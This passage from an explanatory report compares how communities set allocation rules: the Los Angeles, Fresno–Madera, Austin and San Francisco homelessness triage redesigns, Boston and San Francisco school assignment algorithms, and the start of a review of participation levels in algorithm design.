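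That freedom let OPTN change the blood-type points within seven months. It also let the board raise the weight on efficiency, which most groups had ranked near the bottom in 2020, without repeating the exercise. The new weights determine who is offered a lung as soon as the change takes effect. The board must invite public comment within six months of that date, and the change lapses after a year unless the board adopts or replaces it.

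## How local communities have rewritten housing assessment criteria

The food and lung projects included little input from the people who eat the food or wait for the organs. In homeless services, several US communities have involved people who have been homeless in rewriting the assessment that helps decide who gets housing first. Many communities needed a new assessment anyway, because OrgCode announced in December 2020 that they should phase out the one they were using, the VI-SPDAT.

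*Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (Rice, Milburn and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full account of CESTTRR, a three-year project in Los Angeles that began in March 2020. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA)'s 2018 committee on Black homelessness had asked for research on the triage tools. The project aimed to make the questionnaire for single adults more accurate, shorter, less distressing to answer and fairer, especially to Black clients.

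### The two groups in Los Angeles

The researchers first recruited a community advisory board. They sent an application form to 57 people, 47 applied, and the board ended up with 20 members. They favoured applicants who had been homeless or belonged to groups that face discrimination, and sought people from different parts of the county. Of the members, 73% had been homeless, 59% worked for homeless services and 32% worked for public agencies.

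The first two figures add up to 132%, so at least 32% of members had both been homeless and gone on to work in services. These members could explain clients' problems in terms that providers recognise. But someone who works in the system may want different things from someone still sleeping outside.

A separate core planning group brought together about 15 leaders from LAHSA, county health departments, charities and the foundations paying for the work. It met about four times a year and helped set the agenda. For example, it decided the adult questionnaire should come first and asked the researchers to look for a cut-off score. The advisory board had most influence over how the questions are worded and how staff ask them. Both groups advised on what the score should predict and which questions to keep.

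### What a vulnerability score should predict

People had to decide what a score should predict before they could check its accuracy. The researchers offered five possible outcomes that existing records could measure: long-term homelessness, new contact with street outreach, a return from housing or shelter to a less stable situation, death, and a broad measure of serious harm.

Death looks like the obvious choice for a measure of vulnerability. But the records captured only some deaths, and the people in them were much more likely to be White than current clients were, so a tool built on them might have favoured White clients again. The two groups chose the broad measure. It counts a person as having come to harm if at least one of these things happened within two years of the assessment:

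- an emergency visit or overnight stay at a county health facility;
- a stay in a county mental health crisis unit;
- a booking into jail or a period of probation;
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility;
- death, as recorded by the medical examiner.

This is close to what the Pennsylvania tool predicts, so the objection that such measures miss people who stay away from hospitals applies here too. Visits to private hospitals don't count either, and jail bookings partly reflect where the police patrol. Consulting the community gave the choice more legitimacy, but the groups could choose only from what the county already recorded.

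### From 35 questions to 9, then 19

The researchers had 71,747 completed VI-SPDAT questionnaires from 2015 to 2018, covering 54,543 people, and county records showing who later came to harm. They converted each answer to yes or no, then used software to search for the number of points per question that best predicted harm. Staff can still add up the score on paper.

Some of the people in the records had since received housing, which may have kept them out of hospital or jail. Without a correction, the software would have learned to treat similar people as low-risk. This could have lowered Black clients' scores in particular, because they had received permanent housing at higher rates than others. The researchers replaced the recorded outcomes of people who had moved into housing with estimates based on similar people who had not. Their results barely changed when they assumed instead that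 housing had no effect or a much larger one.

The first version had nine questions. Members of both groups objected that it was too short and left out important matters, so the researchers ran the software on 1,000 random resamples of the data and listed every question that earned points at least once. The final version had 19 questions, each worth at least one point. The ten extra questions made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias, but people are unlikely to trust a score that leaves out what they see as their main problem.

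Even the longer list omits the old questions about being attacked while homeless and about mental illness that makes it hard to live alone.

The researchers also changed one of the weights the software had produced. It gave 14 points to anyone detained by law enforcement for more than 24 hours in the past six months, while other questions earned between 1 and 3. The researchers thought such an outlier would make the score harder to accept and interpret, so they tried every value from 0 to 14 and settled on 5, which kept accuracy and bias within their targets.

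### Rewording by vote and role-play

In a survey of 45 providers from 18 agencies, only 13% thought the VI-SPDAT worked "very well" for White clients, and 6% for Black clients. More than two-thirds said the sensitivity of the questions was a serious problem. In 30 interviews, providers and clients said that staff often asked about drugs, violence and arrests at the first meeting, before the client had any reason to trust them.

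Board members marked the questions that were unclear, intrusive or likely to bring back trauma. They wrote alternatives and voted on them in an online survey. They then tried out the winning versions in role-plays, in which members who worked as providers interviewed members who had been homeless. The old questionnaire asked about "legal stuff" that might lead to jail, fines or trouble renting. The new one asks about legal affairs that could make it harder to get housing, and gives examples such as an eviction or a debt to a public housing authority.

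The board also changed how staff conduct the interview. Staff should wait to start until they know the client, find a private place, and ask whether the client would prefer an interviewer of the same race, gender or sexual orientation. The script tells staff to pause after painful questions and to promise clients that answering "yes" about drugs won't lead to punishment.

Eighteen case managers from nine agencies tried the new questionnaire with 36 clients in the summer of 2022. The two groups then asked for more Black, older and transgender participants, and the team added 13 clients in spring 2023. Of the 49 clients, 98% were comfortable with the process and 90% thought the questions gave a good picture of their experience of homelessness. Among the 30 who remembered the VI-SPDAT, 55% preferred the new version. Case managers liked that it was shorter, and several thought clients answered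 more honestly.

The pilot is good evidence that people can use the questionnaire without distress. It provides little evidence about whether the scores are right, because the researchers didn't keep clients' answers and nobody got housing based on them. Case managers picked clients they already knew, and each client received $60, so an ordinary interview may go less smoothly.

### How much accuracy and fairness improved

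The team measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen person who later came to harm had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. This probability is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect tool. To measure bias, they looked only at people who came to harm and averaged how far the predicted risk fell short of 100%, so a predicted risk of 40% counts as a miss of 60 percentage points. If the average miss is larger for Black people than for White people, the tool underestimates the risk to Black people more.

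The table also includes a version that the software optimised for accuracy alone.

| | VI-SPDAT | Accuracy alone | Final tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Average miss, White people | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.6% |
| Average miss, Black people | 60.0% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| Average miss, Latino people | 57.3% | 55.1% | 60.8% |
| Gap between Black and White people | 5.9 points | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |

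The final tool was modestly more accurate than the VI-SPDAT. Among the tenth of people it scored highest, 57% later came to harm, compared with 49% of the VI-SPDAT's highest-scoring tenth. A model using about 100 facts, many from county records, reached 0.83. But like the Pennsylvania system, it would have produced scores that workers could neither check by hand nor explain.

The racial gap almost disappeared, mainly because the average miss for White people rose by 6.5 points. The average miss for Black people also rose, by 1.3 points, so the tool became "less biased" without getting better at identifying danger to Black people. The increase need not hurt Black clients, because a queue depends on where people stand relative to one another.

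To close the gap, the researchers altered the software's training records. They relabelled some of the lowest-risk people in the advantaged group who had come to harm as unharmed, and some of the highest-risk people in the disadvantaged group who had not come to harm as harmed. They repeated this until every gap was below 1 point, with accuracy still above 0.60.

The version optimised for accuracy had already closed most of the racial gap, with smaller misses for all three groups in the table, but it created a 3.8-point gap that disadvantaged people aged 60 and over. Another community could reasonably have preferred this version. The researchers chose the targets themselves, then showed both groups the trade-offs and asked for their views before finishing the tool.

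All these figures come from answers to the old questions. The researchers expect people to disclose more under the new wording and in a calmer interview, which would raise scores even if their circumstances had not changed. The points may therefore need adjusting once enough people have answered the new version.

### Adoption, and the two cautions

Los Angeles eventually adopted a tool of this kind. In October 2023, adults still needed a triage score of 8 or more and identity documents on file to be considered for supportive housing, according to *LA CES Shifting to Doc Ready Housing Referrals* (2023). By April 2026, the county was training staff to use the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) describes it as a revised 19-item questionnaire that replaces the VI-SPDAT and assesses the risk of "adverse events", the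 term Rice and colleagues used for their measure of harm.

Rice and colleagues advise other communities to copy their process rather than their questionnaire, because its scoring reflects Los Angeles clients and records and the priorities of two local groups. Even within the county, they want separate work on tools for families and young people, who may face different dangers. In earlier work on young people, communities chose to predict homelessness lasting five years or more.

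They also warn that a fair score isn't enough to decide who should get a home, or which kind. The county's notice says staff can use the tool to help connect people to "the right type of housing", but this is safe only if staff also consider other information.

The researchers recommended a priority flag for supportive housing for people who score 17 or more, without excluding anyone who scores lower. Based on past answers, about 5% of people would get the flag, while more than 60% had reached the old threshold of 8. A lower threshold would have widened the racial gaps again. By the points printed on the questionnaire, someone with no recent detention can score at most 21 and needs 17 of those points to get the flag, while someone who has recently been detained needs only 12 of them.

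Under the fairer score, Black people would make up 45% of those with the flag. They made up 51% of the people who received supportive housing between 2016 and 2018, when staff also considered other factors. If Los Angeles had given supportive housing only to people with the flag, the fairer score would therefore have reduced Black clients' share of it. A separate policy, *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), sets out how staff in Los Angeles prioritise and match people.

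### Fresno and Madera: two scores instead of one

Fresno and Madera, neighbouring counties in California's Central Valley, share a Continuum of Care, which counted 4,493 homeless people in 2023. *Fresno Madera Continuum of Care Coordinated Entry System Matching Assessment Tool Development* (Hedrick, Ward and colleagues, 2025) describes how the area replaced the VI-SPDAT. University researchers met every two weeks with a lived-experience board, local officials, providers and Homebase, an organisation that advised on federal rules.

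They decided to score vulnerability and acuity separately. Vulnerability is the harm a household faces if its needs go unmet, and covers age, illness, disability and exposure to violence. Acuity is the amount of support someone needs to stay housed. A frail 70-year-old who has always paid the rent may be highly vulnerable but need little support, while a fit 30-year-old with a brain injury may need daily help, and a single score can't show this difference.

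The questions cover housing history, work, health, trauma, domestic violence and legal trouble. Board members had said that sharing personal information with strangers is uncomfortable, so the team removed any question that staff had already asked at intake.

The participants struggled to agree on which groups to prioritise. This left the researchers unsure what to ask and how to word it, confused people giving feedback, and delayed the pilot. Hedrick and colleagues advise other places to work out whom their current rules favour, and decide whether they want that, before writing a new tool. The Los Angeles board, by contrast, discussed what the score should predict before it started on the wording.

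Fresno now scores people on both acuity and vulnerability. According to ECHO's *Review of Best Practices to Inform Austin/Travis County CE Redesign* (2026), acuity determines which band of housing a person belongs in, and vulnerability determines their order within that band. A case manager who thinks a match is wrong can ask for it to be reconsidered. For the review, staff of Austin's coordinating agency interviewed their counterparts in 11 places.

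### Austin: questions chosen for who says yes

Austin has rewritten its criteria once and is now redesigning the whole system. In 2018 its governing council set up an Equity Task Group of people who had been homeless, providers and advocates. The group found that the median VI-SPDAT score in Austin was one point higher for White people than for Black people. Morris recounts in *Austin Prioritization Index* that the group drafted new questions and tested them with homeless people who had just completed the old assessment.

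Analysts then compared more than 2,300 responses by group. They kept new questions that Black people, or non-White people in general, answered yes to more often. The task group's drafts included questions about high blood pressure, for example, and about growing up in a household with several generations. The analysts also kept six VI-SPDAT questions that transgender and non-binary people answered yes to more often.

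If 60% of Black people and 40% of White people answer yes to a one-point question, the question raises the Black average by 0.2 points relative to the White average. Five such questions would cancel a one-point gap in the averages.

Austin's test can't show whether any question identifies people in danger. A question about high blood pressure plausibly does, but it's less obvious that one about growing up with grandparents in the house does. The statistical tests show only that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in answers, but Morris's page presents them as giving at least 99.5% confidence that most of the questions will make outcomes fairer. Los Angeles started from harm and then adjusted for race, whereas Austin started from race and gender and relied on its task group to judge harm.

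Staff later reported higher scores for Black and Brown people, as the choice of questions was bound to produce. By 2026, providers were saying that the city's assessment did not reflect how vulnerable people were. They also thought that the process caused harm and that people needed more support after moving in.

ECHO's *Redesigning our front door* (2026) describes the response. Staff held focus groups with 130 providers and other stakeholders. They also held two for people who were homeless at the time, and asked local partners, including members of a homelessness advisory council, to interview others individually. ECHO planned to put a proposal to the governing council in July 2026 and begin a pilot in August. In the meantime, ECHO's *Medical Complexity Policy Recommendations* (2026) include a draft policy that would let staff override the list for people whose health is at serious risk.

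### San Francisco: a seat in running the system

San Francisco put more effort into choosing who would oversee the changes. After an outside evaluation and three public meetings, the city appointed a workgroup of 15 community members and 6 officials, giving priority to people from the groups most affected by homelessness. According to the San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing's *Coordinated Entry Redesign Overview*, members gave four hours a week from October 2022 to January 2023. Their recommendations went beyond a questionnaire to cover programme design, performance measures and how services should work. The overview describes this process but doesn't list criteria for ranking clients.

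The workgroup presented its recommendations to providers, people who had been homeless and the public in February 2023, and the city's homelessness board voted on them in April. The city then set up a second committee, with 25 outside members and 2 officials, to help implement them. Its members serve on an ongoing basis. The June 2026 agenda in the Local Homeless Coordinating Board's *Coordinated Entry Committee* (2026) still included progress on the recommendations.

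| | Who took part | Criteria | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 20-member advisory board; about 15 agency leaders and funders | Predicted risk of hospital, crisis care, jail, addiction diagnosis or death | New tool in use by April 2026 |
| Fresno–Madera | Lived-experience board, officials, providers, researchers | Support needed, then exposure to harm | In use |
| San Francisco | 15 community members and 6 officials | Recommendations on the whole system | Still putting them into practice in June 2026 |
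| Austin, first redesign | Task group of formerly homeless people, providers and advocates | Risks more common among Black, non-White or transgender people | Adopted; new redesign under way |
| Austin, 2026 redesign | 130 stakeholders, plus interviews and groups with homeless people | To be decided in the redesign | Pilot planned for August 2026 |

### Why places choose differently

The available data explain part of the difference. Los Angeles could define vulnerability by later events because the county links homelessness records to those of its hospitals, jails and medical examiner. Fresno told ECHO that it uses no outside data, so it has to rely on what clients and case managers report.

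Values explain much of the remaining differences between communities, and ECHO's interviews show how widely those values vary. Boston ranks people only by how long they have been homeless and doesn't measure vulnerability. It reasons that people who can find a way out alone do so within 90 days, and that time is the most objective measure for everyone else. Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, has ranked single adults mainly by medical fragility since 2023. Denver considers people for supportive housing only after at least 36 months of homelessness and gives priority to those with three or more disabling conditions.

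Suppose three people want the same supportive housing unit, and all of them meet its entry conditions.

| Person | Time homeless | Health | Support needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 years | Fairly good | A little |
| B | 1 year | Severe heart and lung disease | Some |
| C | 2 years | Schizophrenia, repeatedly attacked | Daily |

Boston's rule would pick A, and Hennepin's would probably pick B. Fresno's would pick C if the unit is meant for people who need intensive support. A, B and C each fail at least one of Denver's two conditions. Each rule has a sensible rationale, as Elster's work on local justice would suggest.

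### The steps from recruitment to revision

Despite these differences, the redesigns follow a broadly similar sequence.

1. A body with authority over the system asks for the change, and organisers recruit people who have been homeless alongside providers and officials. In Los Angeles, agency leaders had their own group, while San Francisco put officials and community members in one.
2. The participants find out what is wrong with the present system. Los Angeles used records, a survey and interviews, and San Francisco commissioned an evaluation.
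3. They decide what the new system should achieve. Fresno's experience suggests finishing this step before anyone drafts a question.
4. Staff or researchers turn the decision into questions, scores or recommendations and bring them back for comment. In Los Angeles, this is when the nine-question version failed.
5. The community tries the new system on a small scale where it can, and a governing body approves it.
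6. Someone keeps checking the results and revising the rules.

The last step is easy to neglect because a project's funding and its advisory board often end together. Some places have therefore made the board permanent. In Memphis, a council of 8 to 10 people meets every month to examine a different part of the system. Portland also keeps a lived-experience board, and Street Voices of Change has ongoing influence on policy in Hennepin County. A permanent board can notice when staff start to skip the pauses in an interview, or when a rule has an unexpected effect. But its members may come to see the system as insiders do, so a community needs to keep recruiting people who have recently been in the queue.

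### Whether local choice improves results

The Los Angeles project partly tests whether local redesign produces better matches as well as fairer procedures, as its supporters hope. Its tool predicts harm somewhat better than the VI-SPDAT, but the gain came from fitting the points to county records. The ten questions added at the community's request neither improved nor worsened the predictions. The two groups mainly contributed by deciding what counted as harm and how staff should ask about it. Measuring accuracy can't show whether they chose a good definition of harm. Better wording might lead to more honest answers, but the accuracy test used answers given before the rewording.

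The other redesigns offer less evidence about outcomes. Hedrick and colleagues describe how Fresno's tool was developed but give no figures on who got housed or stayed housed. Austin has reported higher scores for the groups it wanted to help, and San Francisco has tracked its progress on recommendations. ECHO found no model in its interviews that had been shown to be better than the others. Six places described how they record unmet needs, and most said they had no formal method, so it is hard to know how the people they passed over have fared.

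The St. Louis simulation is more encouraging because the community's rules did slightly better than the services people actually received, but it relies on predicted outcomes.

A simple comparison of results before and after a new tool would be misleading, because other changes also affect who gets a home. In Los Angeles, these included the pandemic, the centralisation of matching and changes in funding. An agency could learn more by introducing a new tool in some districts a few months before others, or by asking a sample of clients both sets of questions. Los Angeles could also use the county records again to follow people who were assessed with the new questionnaire but received no housing. Two years of records would show whether those with high scores came to more harm than those with low scores.

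## School assignment in Boston and San Francisco: chosen properties in use

Most of the homelessness redesigns are too recent to show how a community's chosen properties work out over the years, but school districts have a longer record. Boston changed its assignment rule in 2005, after two years of analysis and public discussion. San Francisco introduced a similar system in 2011 and voted to replace it in 2018. In both cities, families rank the schools they want, the district decides who has priority at each school, and software uses both to assign places.

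### Boston's old rule

Boston's old software gave each school's seats to the children who had listed that school first, in order of priority, and used second choices only to fill any seats left over. A child who did not get their first choice could therefore lose a seat at their second-choice school to a child with lower priority who had listed it first.

Some parents understood this well. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006), written by economists who advised the district, quotes a parents' group that taught its members to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. The district's own guide told parents to "consider choosing less popular schools". The Lyndon school had 50 places. 151 families listed it first and only 45 listed it second.

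Other families didn't know the trick. Of the 15,135 students in the economists' data, 2,910 wasted their second choice by listing two oversubscribed schools at the top. About 27% of these students got no school on their list, compared with 5% to 8% of all students. Part of that gap exists because these families wanted popular schools. But when the economists reran the assignment, they found that 63 of the unassigned students would have got a school on their list if they had just deleted their second choice. This small number is a minimum, because other changes to the lists would have helped more students.

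### Two replacements and three students

The economists offered two algorithms that make it safe to rank schools honestly. An invented example shows how they differ. The schools Oak, Elm and Pine have one seat each and, as in Boston, siblings of current pupils have priority over children who live within walking distance.

| Student | Ranking | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Elm, Oak, Pine | Has a sibling at Oak |
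| Ben | Oak, Elm, Pine | Has a sibling at Elm |
| Cleo | Oak, Elm, Pine | Lives within walking distance of Oak |

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, makes only provisional offers until the end.

1. Ana applies to Elm and holds its seat. Ben and Cleo apply to Oak, and Cleo holds the seat because she lives nearby.
2. Ben applies to his second choice, Elm. His sibling priority puts him ahead of Ana, so she loses the seat.
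3. Ana applies to Oak, where her own sibling priority puts her ahead of Cleo.
4. Cleo applies to Elm, where Ben has priority, and then to Pine, which has a free seat. Nobody is left without a place, so the offers become final.

Top trading cycles lets students exchange their priorities. The software draws an arrow from each student to their favourite school and from each school to the student with the highest priority there. Ana's arrow leads to Elm, Elm's to Ben, Ben's to Oak, and Oak's back to Ana. Each student in the loop gets the school they point to, so Ana gets Elm and Ben gets Oak. The software then removes them and repeats the process with the remaining students, and Cleo gets Pine.

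| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Boston rule | Elm (1st choice) | Pine (3rd) | Oak (1st) |
| Deferred acceptance | Oak (2nd) | Elm (2nd) | Pine (3rd) |
| Top trading cycles | Elm (1st) | Oak (1st) | Pine (3rd) |

An assignment is stable if no student prefers a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. It is efficient if no student can move to a school they like better without making another student worse off. A rule is strategy-proof if no family can do better by submitting a false ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out such rules for school assignment, because each family cares only about its own child's place.

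Both algorithms are strategy-proof. The old rule wasn't, since Ben could have got Elm by listing it first. Deferred acceptance is always stable but not always efficient: Ana and Ben could swap schools and both be better off, without making Cleo worse off. Top trading cycles is efficient but not always stable, because Ben ends up at Oak, where Cleo had the stronger claim. No assignment in this example has both properties, so a district has to choose between them.

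### Why officials chose deferred acceptance

A taskforce of community members first recommended top trading cycles, after more than a year of meetings with parents. District staff recommended deferred acceptance instead, and the School Committee adopted it in July 2005.

The slides in Boston Public Schools' *Recommendation to Implement A New BPS Assignment Algorithm* (2005) give three objections to trading priorities. First, trading defeats the purpose for which the district grants them. In the example, Ana has priority so that she can go to school with her sibling, but Ben uses it to get into a school where he has no sibling. Second, families might list a school they didn't want in the hope of a trade. Third, parents would find the process harder to follow because the software does the trading out of sight.

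The objection about families' hopes concerns what parents might believe, since a false ranking can't help them under either algorithm. The objection about purpose is a difference of values. In the slides, the question is whether the district or the parents "own" a priority. The economists likewise told the committee that it should choose top trading cycles if nobody minded two families trading. At first nobody seemed to mind, but opinion shifted as more people joined the discussion.

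For most families, the choice between the two algorithms mattered much less than dropping the old rule. On the lists families had actually submitted for elementary school, 73.7% would have got their first choice under deferred acceptance and 74.1% under top trading cycles. The old rule gave 77.9% their first choice, but many of those parents had listed a school first because they could get in. Staff warned the committee that the share getting their first choice would probably fall further once parents felt free to list popular schools. The superintendent argued mainly that the change would let families list their true choices without reducing their chances of getting a school. The change would also reduce the harm to parents "who do not strategize or do not strategize well".

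Boston therefore got the property it had asked for, and the economists had proved that the algorithm would deliver it. The proofs cover only the ranking, not which schools a family may choose from or how good those schools are. The 2003 consultation had also considered six ways to redraw the city's school zones, but the committee adopted none of them.

When the district later reconsidered its school zones, the MIT School Effectiveness and Inequality Initiative estimated the trade-offs between several plans in *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston*. It deliberately recommended none of them, so that policymakers and the community could apply their own priorities. Boston moved to a system in which a child's home address determines which schools are offered. According to the Dorchester Reporter's *Report asserts that assignment system fails city's minority students*, a review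 found that the district had mishandled the change and that racial and geographic integration had fallen, though not by an alarming amount.

### What San Francisco wanted from its algorithm

San Francisco's neighbourhoods have long been segregated, and so were schools that took children from nearby. In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) began letting families rank as many schools as they liked, anywhere in the city. It assigned places using a version of top trading cycles. At elementary schools, siblings had first priority, followed by children from the areas whose schools had the lowest test scores.

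In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) compared what the district intended with what happened. They read the district's policy documents, interviewed 13 parents, analysed 128 online posts and comments, and examined records of the 4,594 children who applied for kindergarten in 2017. They grouped the district's goals into four values.

| Value | What the designers counted on | What happened |
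|---|---|---|
| Transparency, predictability and simplicity | Parents would understand the rule and rank honestly | No parent in the interviews felt sure how it worked, and some parents tried to game it |
| Equity and diversity | All families could make equal use of a free choice | Lack of time, money, transport or English restricted some families |
| Quality schools | Competition for pupils would push weaker schools to improve | Parents relied on reputation, and schools with few resources struggled to fill their places |
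| Community and continuity | Local schools had room for local children | Some schools were too small for their own areas |

The algorithm was strategy-proof, but this helped little because parents didn't know or believe it. One parent had heard both that she should list as many schools as possible and that she should list only two. The second advice is wrong, since leaving schools off the list can't improve a child's chances at the others. Chance only broke ties between children with equal priority, yet parents called the whole system "the lottery". One said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." Boston's officials had feared that parents wouldn't understand top trading cycles. San Francisco's experience fits that fear, although deferred acceptance might have confused parents just as much.

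Families in the priority areas ranked 5.5 schools on average, other families 11.6, and White families 16.5. Robertson and colleagues suggest that advantaged parents may have strategised more. They also offer a simpler explanation, which seems more likely: 96% of children with the area priority got their first choice, so their parents had little reason to write a long list.

### First choices and unequal schools

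That 96% compares with 58% for everyone else. Judged by first choices alone, the system strongly favoured disadvantaged children, but looking at the schools where they enrolled leads to a different conclusion. Robertson and colleagues used the share of eight- and nine-year-olds who met the state standard in English as a rough measure of a school's resources.

| | Share of pupils meeting the standard |
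|---|---|
| Average neighbourhood school of children with area priority | 31.6% |
| Schools where those children enrolled | 45.0% |
| Schools where other children enrolled | 57.2% |

The priority seems to have helped, since these children attended schools with better results than the ones near home, but about half the gap remained. A priority doesn't provide transport, and one mother without a car described turning down a school because she couldn't walk her kindergartner, who had special needs, uphill in the rain. Black parents had also told the district that their children faced racism in mixed classrooms, which is a reason not to rank such schools first. The priority was also based on address, so it missed nearly half of the Black children who applied.

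In December 2018 the school board voted to replace the system after finding that segregation had increased since 2011. The district had therefore missed its first goal, which was to reduce segregation, but this doesn't show that free choice caused the increase. Rents, private schooling and the city's population may also have changed, and we can't observe what would have happened if San Francisco had kept neighbourhood schools.

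One finding does allow a rough comparison, since many schools had become more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. If every school enrolled the local children, its pupils would roughly match its area, so the finding suggests that families' choices added to the segregation. Private schools complicate this inference, because a neighbourhood's population includes children who never enter the public system. The tie-breaking numbers could provide a cleaner test. When two children have the same list and the same priority but end up at different schools by chance, comparing them is a fair way to compare those schools, but not to evaluate the whole system.

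The district could have foreseen part of the problem without data on results. Its algorithm satisfied families' rankings as far as possible, and those rankings already differed by race and income, so schools would have been segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

### What a ranked list leaves out

Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their San Francisco interviews mostly reached well-off parents. All 12 who gave their background had a graduate in the household, and none identified as Black. *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, a later study by Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, partly corrects this by combining the 13 San Francisco interviews with 14 from neighbouring Oakland, where the team sought out low-income families, families of colour and people with limited English. Ten of the 14 were parents, and four worked in schools, the district office or a charity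 that helped families apply. The later study extends the earlier one but doesn't independently confirm it, because about half the interviews are the same.

It finds that the format for stating preferences limits what families can ask for. A ranked list shows that a mother prefers one school to another, but not why or by how much. An Oakland mother walked her son to school until she learned to drive, because the bus took so long. Another watched her son change under a teacher who treated him badly. A father whose daughter cried on the way to school every day couldn't explain the problem to the principal because of a language barrier. None of these parents could have used a ranked list to ask for a reliable bus, a kinder classroom or an interpreter. If no school met a family's needs, their first choice was only the least bad option, but the district's statistics would still count assignment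 to it as a success.

This can also lead officials to the wrong remedy. If few poor families apply to a well-resourced school, the district may conclude that they haven't heard of it and send out leaflets, when the families need transport.

Filling in the form also takes work. Parents described touring schools as close to a full-time job, and a single mother in Oakland took a week-long class on how to apply. People with less time relied on friends and Facebook groups, where stereotypes about schools circulate.

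The list also records only what parents want for their own child. Most parents interviewed knew that the system was meant to integrate schools, and many supported that aim in the abstract, but they could act on it only by giving up a place they wanted. An Oakland parent asked about the schools that better-off families avoid, "why would it be okay for me to have to put my baby there?"

One correction would be to let parents put weights on distance, language programmes and other features, but long surveys lose respondents, as the heart-transplant survey did, and every extra question is hardest on parents with the least time. The two-district study suggests shorter menus of schools and personal help with applications. For shared goals such as integration, Robertson and colleagues would have families discuss the aims together and then build the result into the algorithm, rather than rely on thousands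 of private lists to produce it.

### Eight years without a replacement

San Francisco first decided to offer each family fewer schools. SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students* (2020) describes a plan to divide the city into zones, let families choose within their own, and take account of each child's neighbourhood so that every school would reflect its zone. The board approved the plan by 6 votes to 1 after 12 community workshops, 11 committee meetings and simulations by Stanford researchers. The policy left the zone boundaries and the algorithm for staff to work out later.

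The plan never took effect. It was to start in 2022–23 at the earliest, but SFUSD's *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27* (2022) delayed it so that staff could draw the maps. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) then dropped the 2026–27 date, citing "district circumstances", and kept citywide choice.

On 13 October 2026 the board changed direction, voting 5 to 2 for a system that guarantees every child a place at a school near home. Boehm (2026), in *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*, reports that families could still apply to some schools with special programmes, such as language immersion. According to SFUSD (2026), the board will take its final vote on the policy on 13 April 2027, and the new system will start with children who enrol in 2028–29. Until then, the district will keep using the system that the board voted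 to replace in 2018.

The San Francisco school board chose a plan that did worse in its own survey than a rival plan. Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that 48% of nearly 3,000 respondents said the chosen plan would meet their needs, compared with 72% for the rival, which also guaranteed a local place but let families apply to any school with free seats. Board members replied that open choice rewards parents with the time to work the system, while schools in poorer areas lose pupils and money. The superintendent, Maria Su, made a similar case in KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026), saying the school down the street should be "a good option and a certain one".

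The board did show some interest in the community's views. A survey mostly reaches parents who are in touch with the district, and SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* records board members asking for a plan to reach families who had left or never applied. They also wanted staff to bring back what families had said in earlier years instead of asking them again.

But the board's choice may hurt the people it is meant to protect. Parents at the meeting warned that it could harm lower-income families and the city's southeast. The 2017 figures support this concern, as about three-quarters of children with area priority enrolled outside the priority areas, in schools with better results than those near home. A guaranteed local place helps these children only if the local schools improve. The district says it will fund improvements, but Boehm (2026) found in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment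 lottery* that many families doubt this will work.

### Boston's start times and three kinds of failure

Boston's most public failure was its attempt to change school hours. In December 2017 the School Committee approved new goals for start times, and the district published a schedule that researchers at MIT had optimised to meet them. The goals were later starts for teenagers, no late-afternoon finishes for young children, suitable hours for pupils with special needs, and lower transport costs. Each bus serves several schools in a morning, so the district has to stagger their hours, and starting high schools later meant starting elementary schools earlier. Some young children would have started at about 7:15 and finished in the early afternoon. Their parents objected that they would have to rearrange their jobs or pay for hours of extra childcare. The superintendent withdrew the schedule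 before the end of the month.

A system can fail like this because the agency asked the wrong people, modelled the right goals badly, or faced conflicting goals. The remedies differ, so an agency needs to know which cause applies.

If the people left out would have chosen different goals, the likely fault was asking the wrong people. In Boston, a parent of a five-year-old could sincerely support more sleep for teenagers and still reject a 7:15 start for their own child. Showing each school its proposed hours before the vote would have revealed this objection, which questions about general aims don't.

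If people still agree with the goals but the system relies on a false assumption, the likely fault is bad modelling. San Francisco's designers assumed that parents could compare dozens of schools and reach any of them. Interviews with a few parents without cars could have exposed that mistake before 2011, and buses or a shorter list of schools might have corrected it. If Boston's objective gave no weight to disrupting families' routines, a limit on how much any school's hours could change in one year would have helped there too.

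The goals would still conflict even if every family were well informed and the model were accurate. Boston couldn't give everyone a convenient start time with a limited number of buses. San Francisco couldn't both grant families' first choices and integrate its schools while those choices differed by race and income. Further consultation or better software can show how much pursuing one goal would set back the other, but someone still has to choose between them. San Francisco's algorithm in effect favoured first choices, although integration was first on the district's list of goals.

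## How much influence consultation gives: reviews of projects, a welfare case and legal duties

Boston and San Francisco both asked families what they wanted and left the decision to a school board. Holding many workshops doesn't show whether participants changed the result. Several research teams have studied how much influence participants have across many projects, mostly in what researchers call "participatory AI".

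### From hearing the decision to making it

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale with four levels to compare forms of participation such as a survey and a seat on a board: consult, include, collaborate and own. Some other scales start a step lower, with informing people. The housing examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What participants do | Example |
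|---|---|---|
| Inform | Hear what the agency has decided | A leaflet explains the new queue |
| Consult | State their preferences | Clients rank three policies that staff wrote |
| Include | Discuss options that someone else drew up | Clients and caseworkers debate the three policies |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | They write a fourth policy, and the agency picks one of the four |
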